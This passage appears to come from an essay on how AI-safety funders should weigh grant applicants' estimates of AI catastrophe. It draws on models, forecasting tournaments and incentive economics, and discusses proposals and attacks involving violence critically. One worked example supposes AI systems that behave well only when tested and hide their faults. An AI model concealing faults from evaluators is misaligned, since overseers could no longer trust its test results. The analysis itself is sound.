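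This warning is about a, and overestimating a can offset even a very high p. Someone at 99% can accept a b/a of up to 99. But if the true a is only a hundredth of what they believe, their estimate of b/a has to be below about 1, the same limit as for someone at 50% who estimates a correctly. So a pessimist who distrusts clever plans may turn down nearly every project that the table seems to permit.

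Others worry about how the pessimists' audience might act. In the comments on Ladish's post, one reader argued that it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so the post could do harm overall even if it encourages far more people to make good plans than dangerous ones. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. This isn't very reassuring, since one example doesn't show a tendency and the attack still killed people.

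In April 2026 police arrested a suspect after an attack with an incendiary weapon on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The campaigning organisation PauseAI condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). So did the head of another campaigning organisation, the Future of Life Institute, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), PauseAI said that the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence.

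In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains why critics of such attacks so often add that violence wouldn't work. Nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral, so critics only need to argue that it is futile. Funders can refuse to pay for violence without using a formula. These organisations' statements are good evidence of how they would behave with a grant, but much weaker evidence of how a stranger might react to hearing that everyone is about to die.

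MIRI's turn to policy and communications, where it describes candour as a good default, is a more typical response to a very high estimate. Most applications from pessimists are for similar work, or for research whose worst likely outcome is finding nothing. If b is zero, the long-shot condition holds at every estimate, so a funder can skip that check and estimate the size of a.

### When ordinary safety work does harm

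But b is not always zero for respectable projects. One reader of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* objected that Thornley's stranger either helps or does nothing, whereas AI safety work may cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. They added that most people in the field think some respected projects are increasing the risk, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should consider the chance of causing doom as well as the chance of averting it.

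Safety work could do harm in many ways. Research that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more profitable and speed up their development. Campaigns can turn safety into a partisan issue, and a bad regulation may be hard to repeal. A weak safety test can reassure people who should be worried.

Some people who work on AI safety think their efforts have barely more than an even chance of helping. If a grant has a 51% chance of raising the log-odds of survival by a small step and a 49% chance of lowering them by the same step, it is worth only a fiftieth as much as one that is sure to help. To lower the risk by one in a million on average, such a grant would have to be able to move the risk up or down by 50 in a million. A funder may gain more by learning whether a project raises or lowers the risk than by learning whether the risk is 20% or 90%, since a better estimate of the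 risk doesn't change whether a small step helps or harms.

The estimate does affect the answer when a proposal is drastic. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* for a worldwide moratorium on training the most powerful AI systems. He wanted governments to fear a violation more than a war between nations, and to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the moratorium. In the discussion of his proposal, a defender distinguished treaties "with teeth" from naive schemes that only sound as extreme. A critic replied that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks even on countries that had never signed, which would not be treaty enforcement.

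Suppose that such a policy carries a 30% chance of a war that kills half of humanity, and would otherwise succeed in preventing dangerous AI. Counting only people now alive, the expected deaths from war are 15% of humanity. Someone who thinks the AI would have a 95% chance of killing everyone would accept that risk, but someone who thinks the chance is 10% would not. At 20%, the policy leads to slightly fewer expected deaths than the AI would, but a funder would be unwise to rely on this difference because it disappears if the chance of war is 40%. A funder considering a grant to campaign for the policy would also need to know whether the threat would deter anybody, and whether making it would increase the chance of war.

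### What an optimist may overlook

A low estimate can lead to the opposite mistake. Someone who expects things to go well may plan for that outcome and do work that helps only in scenarios where humanity would probably have survived anyway.

Voluntary safety policies may be an example. Several AI companies have published rules for when they would hold back a dangerous system. *Have we already lost?* argues that most of these policies are weaker than Anthropic's, that many never mention withdrawing a system after release, and that Anthropic has since made its own much less strict. A campaign for better voluntary policies helps if companies keep their promises, but the companies most likely to keep them are those that would have been fairly careful anyway.

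Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 90% chance that developers will be careful and a 10% chance that they will be careless. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if they are careful and 80% if they are careless, so the optimist's overall estimate is 12.5%. The careless case contributes 8 of those 12.5 percentage points, or 64% of the risk. If a voluntary policy would reduce the risk from careful developers by the same fraction as a legally binding inspection would reduce the risk from careless ones, the optimist should prefer the inspection. Someone with a reasonable estimate can therefore still choose the wrong project by planning for the most likely case instead of the one that contributes most of the risk.

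An optimist may also stop testing too early. If a model passes every ordinary test, a researcher who expected it to behave well has little reason to check whether it does so only because it is being tested, while a pessimist will keep looking for problems.

This can make the pessimist's project better by the funder's own estimates. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if AI systems are what they seem, and 92% if they learn to hide their faults. An optimistic applicant wants to improve ordinary training, which would remove one part in 100,000 of the risk from systems that are what they seem. A pessimistic applicant wants to build a test for hidden faults, which would remove the same fraction of the risk from systems that hide them. Each project costs $1 million, and the table shows how many of the 8 billion people now alive it would save.

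| Whose probabilities | Chance that systems hide faults | Catastrophe estimate | Better training, lives | Test for hidden faults, lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic applicant | 1% | 3% | 1,580 | 740 |
| Funder | 20% | 20% | 1,280 | 14,700 |
| Pessimistic applicant | 98% | 90% | 32 | 72,000 |

Both applicants have chosen sensibly given what they believe. The funder thinks the pessimist overstates the value of the test almost fivefold, but should still fund the test first because it would save more than 11 times as many lives as the optimist's project. If the pessimist later proposes the long shot in which b is ten times a, the funder should turn it down.

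## Whether a funder should prefer grantees with moderate estimates

A funder who could work out how many lives each project would save, as in that example, would have no reason to care about the applicant's own P(doom). Real funders have to guess, and they rely partly on their opinion of the applicant. They might therefore prefer, other things being equal, to fund people who think that AI catastrophe is a serious but moderate risk, say between 10% and 50%, and that people can prevent it.

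Nobody seems to have argued in print that funders should prefer grantees with moderate estimates, but the case is easy to make. Such grantees have a reason to work on the risk because they take it seriously, and they should work harder than people who have given up, since they think it can be beaten. A moderate estimate may also be a sign of good judgement, and it gives an applicant less reason to gamble on a long shot.

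Preferring grantees with moderate estimates makes sense if they are the ones who think catastrophe can be prevented, but often they aren't. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% may think the outcome is already settled one way or the other, while someone who puts it at 95% may think their own project would help a good deal.

### Whether hope makes people work harder

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), model a person deciding whether to take on a project. It costs them effort c now and brings a benefit V later if it succeeds, which they believe will happen with probability θ. An ordinary discount factor, δ, reduces the value of later rewards, and so does a second factor, β, which is below 1 for people who give too much weight to the present. The person makes the effort only if

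θ > c/(βδV)

Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 0.9, and success is worth ten times as much as the effort required. The person will start work only if they think the chance of success is above 22%, although when they planned the project in advance, before present bias affected the decision, any chance above 11% seemed good enough. If the true chance is 15%, overestimating it at 25% helps them, because they would otherwise put the work off. But if the true chance is 5%, the same overestimate leads them to work on a project that isn't worth the effort. So a funder might want a hopeful grantee when a difficult project needs to be started, and a less hopeful one when someone needs to recognize that it has failed.

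V is in the denominator, so high stakes can make up for a low chance of success. Suppose someone thinks a year of hard work has a one in a million chance of saving humanity, and would willingly give up that year to save a thousand strangers. Saving 8 billion people is then worth 8 million times the value they place on that year, and the formula requires only about 2.2 million. This person should do the work even though they will almost certainly achieve nothing. Few people feel more motivated in proportion to stakes this large, and Ladish's demoralised alignment researcher may be more typical. But MIRI has kept working for years despite very low odds of success.

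In *Looking at the Bright Side* (2018), Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch tested the link between confidence and effort in a Bonn laboratory. They asked 180 people to drag sliders to the middle of a scale that showed no numbers, and paid them €0.05 for each success. In the first round, people placed about 39 of 220 sliders correctly but typically believed they had placed about 107. Half of them then learned their true score. In the last round, everyone could do up to 20 more screens of sliders and leave whenever they liked.

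Among people who hadn't learned their score, those who believed they were better at the task did more screens. The correlation was 0.25, which means that differences in belief account for about 6% of the variation in effort. It was 0.32 among the overconfident, who made up 166 of the 176 people in the analysis. These correlations may understate the link, because 59 people did all 20 screens and might have done more. They are also hard to interpret, because the experimenters measured beliefs after people had finished working. Better evidence is that overconfident people who were told their score did less work than those who weren't.

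*The role of self-confidence in teamwork* (Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto, 2024) reports an experiment that raised or lowered people's confidence with easy or hard quizzes before a team task. Overconfident people worked harder, left less of the work to their teammates and earned the team more money. But confidence can also lead people into work that doesn't suit them. In an experiment reported in *Beliefs and actions* (2018), people with boosted confidence more often chose pay that depended on their ability, and the less able ones were worse off as a result.

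All three experiments concern people's confidence in their own ability, not their confidence that humanity will survive. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person who makes no effort gets nothing, so θ is the difference that effort makes. For a safety researcher, that difference is how much their work raises the chance of survival. A researcher who thinks their work can raise that chance from 1% to 1.1% has more reason to work than one who thinks their work can raise it from 99% to 99.001%.

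Optimism about the outcome could make people lazy. Bénabou and Tirole also consider tasks in which ability and effort are substitutes, typically because the result is pass or fail. A student who is sure of passing may coast. Survival is also pass or fail, so a grantee who thinks humanity will probably survive is more tempted to coast than one who thinks it is close to failing.

A donor's motivation can also grow while their estimate barely changes. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* explains one donor's decision to put existential risk first. The donor's P(doom) had hardly risen, but the threat had become "more visceral", and the donor had decided to stop letting a distaste for the subject override the arguments.

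The evidence therefore supports funding people who believe in their own projects, and a funder can ask them about this directly. The effect of that belief is probably small compared with the effect of which project they choose. If hope makes a grantee work 20% harder, the grant might do 20% more good, but the pessimist's test for hidden faults saved 11 times as many lives as the optimist's training work. A funder can usually tell how hard somebody works from what they did with their last grant.

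### Whether an extreme estimate shows poor judgement

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Nobody can check this for human extinction, which can happen at most once and would leave no one to score the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about AI that matches human abilities. It recommends testing forecasters on milestones 6 to 24 months away, but calls inferring long-range accuracy from those scores an open problem.

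An extreme estimate needs strong evidence. Moving from a 20% estimate to 99% requires evidence about 400 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Moving from 20% to 1% requires evidence about 25 times as likely if catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. A funder whose own estimate is 20% can fairly ask an applicant at 99% or 1% what that evidence is. But an unusual estimate isn't a sign of poor judgement if the applicant has a good answer.

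The largest test of whether good forecasters give lower estimates began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 people, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute published the first results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and it compared them with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

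| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Median chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Chance given to AI's gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average chance given to that result and three other AI benchmark results that came true | 24.6% | 9.7% |

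The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every kind of danger, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. They were almost equally accurate across all the questions that had been resolved, so their accuracy gives little reason to trust the superforecasters' lower estimates more. When the institute compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

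The experts, who were the more worried group, did better than the superforecasters on the AI questions. A realistic ratio is that the four results favour the experts' view of AI progress by 2 or 4 to 1. The ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but all four depended on AI models improving quickly. This is evidence about the speed of AI progress, and a person can expect fast progress without expecting it to kill everyone. The experts were also further off on climate technology. Their median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times the true amount, while the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts may expect all technology to move fast, and happened to be right about AI.

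The published study of the tournament offers better support for the rule. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast is remote. The most worried people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI's long-term risks. Across the whole tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

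Misjudging other people's opinions could spoil an advocacy project that depends on knowing what officials already believe. But it is much weaker evidence of an error about AI, because someone can be right about a danger while misjudging how many others have noticed it. Four months of paid argument also barely changed either side's views, so if people were defending their existing views, the sceptics were probably doing it too.

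The experts were not a fair sample either. Readers commenting on the results noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another pointed out that several forecasters with excellent recent records give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this sample was tiny and picked by someone who agreed with them.

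Whether an estimate counts as moderate depends on how the funder asks for it. When the institute surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute thought that the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, though nobody had tested it. If asking for odds lowered applicants' estimates by only a factor of 1,000, an applicant who would have answered 10% could answer 0.01%.

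An applicant's judgement may still matter to a grant, and a funder can test it by asking for forecasts of events that will soon have answers. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would cause a single event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave a slightly higher probability (70%) than the median expert (62%). A funder would learn more about an applicant's judgement from a similar question with a two-year deadline than from their P(doom), and would learn even more from 20 such questions.

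### What a funder can learn from people who disagree

A funder also pays researchers to find things out, and an applicant who agrees with the funder may be a poor choice for that work. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser and a decision-maker who want the same thing but start with different beliefs about the facts. In their model, a larger disagreement makes the adviser work harder to gather evidence but also hide more of it.

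Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that a popular training method is dangerous, and an applicant thinks there is an 80% chance. The applicant offers to run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time.

| | Funder's estimate | Applicant's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 80% |
| After a result that points to danger | 50% | 94% |
| After a result that points to safety | 6% | 50% |

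An applicant who shared the funder's 20% estimate would expect the test to leave that estimate unchanged on average. The pessimist thinks the result will probably point to danger, and so expects the funder's estimate to rise to 36% on average. This gives the pessimist an extra reason to do the test, which Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive.

If the result points to safety, the pessimist still thinks there is a 50% chance of danger. They keep quiet because they believe that reporting the result would mislead the funder, whose estimate would drop to 6%. (In this example they can hide a result but can't invent one.) The funder knows this, so silence also lowers the funder's estimate, from 20% to about 14% if half of all such tests give no result. The pessimist therefore has another reason to work hard, which is to avoid having no result to report.

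Hidden results matter only if they would have changed the funder's decision. Suppose the funder supports work that uses the method only if its own estimate is 40% or lower. If it starts at 20%, only a result that points to danger could change its decision, and the pessimistic applicant will report that result, so the funder gets the extra effort and loses nothing. If the funder starts at 60% and the applicant at 95%, a result that points to safety should lower the funder's estimate to 27% and change its decision. But the applicant hides the result, and the silence lowers the estimate only to 50%, so the funder keeps refusing to support a method it would otherwise have accepted.

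Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees to some extent. This counts against preferring grantees with moderate estimates, because a funder who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and hires only people near 20% gets researchers with no motive to change the funder's mind. Researchers at 2% would have that motive, as pessimists do, and a funder could pay one of them to look for evidence of safety and a pessimist to look for evidence of danger.

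The result applies best to grants for research that could change the funder's mind. It has little bearing on a grant to train engineers, which isn't meant to produce evidence. It also assumes that the adviser cares only about getting the decision right, whereas a grantee may also want another grant, and so may tell the funder what it seems to want to hear. However, a foundation can limit concealment by requiring researchers to register their tests in advance and publish every result, which makes it less risky to fund people who disagree with it more strongly.

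### What applicants will say if the number counts

The rule also has to work once applicants know about it. An applicant's P(doom) is what economists call cheap talk, a statement that takes no effort to make and that nobody can verify. Suppose 100 people apply for grants. Thirty believe the risk is 95%, 50 believe it is 20%, and 20 believe it is 2%. If everyone is honest, the rule selects exactly the 50 moderates.

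If all 100 applicants want the money more than they mind lying, they will all say 20%. The funder then learns nothing new, since it already knew that half of them are moderates. If it favored high estimates instead, they would all say 95%.

A mixture of honest and dishonest applicants is more realistic, and in one way worse, because the rule then raises the share of applicants willing to misreport their views for a grant. Suppose that half of the 50 people with extreme estimates are willing to lie. Then 75 applicants will say 20%, and 50 of them will mean it. The rule turns away the other 25 applicants, all of whom told the truth. The share willing to misreport rises from at least a quarter of all applicants to at least a third of those who pass. This makes the pool of grantees worse for a funder who also cares about candour in reporting results.

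Applicants could satisfy a preference for moderate estimates without lying. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher without further safety work than it is overall can give whichever number suits the funder, and so can someone whose estimate depends on how fast AI progresses. People who have already published a high estimate have less room to do this, so the preference would most disadvantage those who stated their views openly. Younger researchers would learn to keep theirs to themselves.

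A funder can sometimes use payments to get honest reports. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) shows that an employer can design payments that make someone investigate a question and report truthfully, even if the employer can't observe how they investigated or what they found. If the person doesn't mind financial risk, the employer can do as well as if it could observe both, provided that the person doesn't have to learn too much, can learn it easily, or can face a large enough penalty. Penalties could work for a forecast of what a project will have achieved in a year, but not for P(doom), because nobody could collect one after an extinction.

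The simplest remedy is for the funder to announce that it will use its own estimate of the risk to value every project. Applicants then gain much less from misstating their own estimates, and those who disagree with the funder can explain why.

### Asking what the project changes

A funder would learn more by asking applicants how likely they think catastrophe would be with and without their project, and why. The difference between the two probabilities is the applicant's estimate of Δ, which is what the funder needs, and the funder can judge from the applicant's reasoning whether the estimate is usable.

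Suppose two applicants each ask for $1 million. Applicant A thinks their project would lower the risk from 95% to 94.5%, and Applicant B thinks theirs would lower it from 15% to 14.9%. A claims to remove five times as much risk as B. The funder puts the risk at 30%, so the table converts both claims to that starting point, using the three kinds of reduction described at the beginning.

| What stays the same at 30% | Points removed by A | Points removed by B |
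|---|---|---|
| The absolute reduction | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The relative reduction | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| The log-odds step | 2.1 | 0.17 |

A's project is about 12 times as good as B's in the bottom row and slightly worse in the middle row, so the funder can't rank the two from the four numbers alone. Choosing B because 15% sounds more sensible would be a mistake.

Which row applies depends on the reasons for A's estimate. Suppose A wants to campaign for an international halt to AI development. A thinks that catastrophe is certain without a halt and that the campaign would raise the chance of a halt from 5% to 5.5%. The funder agrees with A about the chances of a halt but thinks the risk without one is only about 32%. By the funder's estimate, the campaign would therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.16 percentage points (32% of 0.5), as in the middle row.

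B wants to look for a way to fix a particular fault in AI systems, and thinks the search has a 1% chance of success. B estimates the total risk of catastrophe at 15% and attributes 10 percentage points of that to the fault, so by B's estimate the project would reduce the risk by 0.1 points. The funder estimates the total risk at 30% and attributes 20 points to the fault, so with the same 1% chance of success, it expects the project to reduce the risk by 0.2 points. The funder therefore values B's project at twice what B claims and A's at a third of what A claims, without accusing either of bad judgement.

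If A had instead proposed research, and had good reason to think it would multiply the odds of survival by the same factor no matter how hard the problem is, the bottom row would apply. A funder who rejected A because of the high estimate would have missed an excellent project.

The funder can still use A's 95% to check whether A's claim is plausible. If the risk is 95% now, all past safety work can have removed at most 5 percentage points. Suppose, as in the running example, that the field has already received $200 million. Then each $1 million has removed at most 0.025 points on average, and A is claiming at least 20 times that. A may have a good explanation, such as that earlier money went to the wrong kind of work, or that later steps achieve more than earlier ones, as they did for Coral. B's estimate doesn't call for such an explanation, because past work could have removed a lot of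 risk and still left 15%.

Both applicants still claim enormous reductions in risk, 5,000 and 1,000 times the one in a million that the running example assumed, and both have an obvious motive to exaggerate. Asking for the risk with and without the project doesn't solve this, because applicants can give any figures they like, and nobody can tell by introspection whether they believe 95% or 94.5%. So the funder should ask about the parts of each claim that someone can check. It can ask A which governments the campaign expects to influence and what they will have done by the end of the year, and ask B how often similar searches have succeeded. If B's 1% turns out to be 0.5%, B's project removes 0.1 percentage points of risk by the funder's estimate, and A's becomes the better grant.
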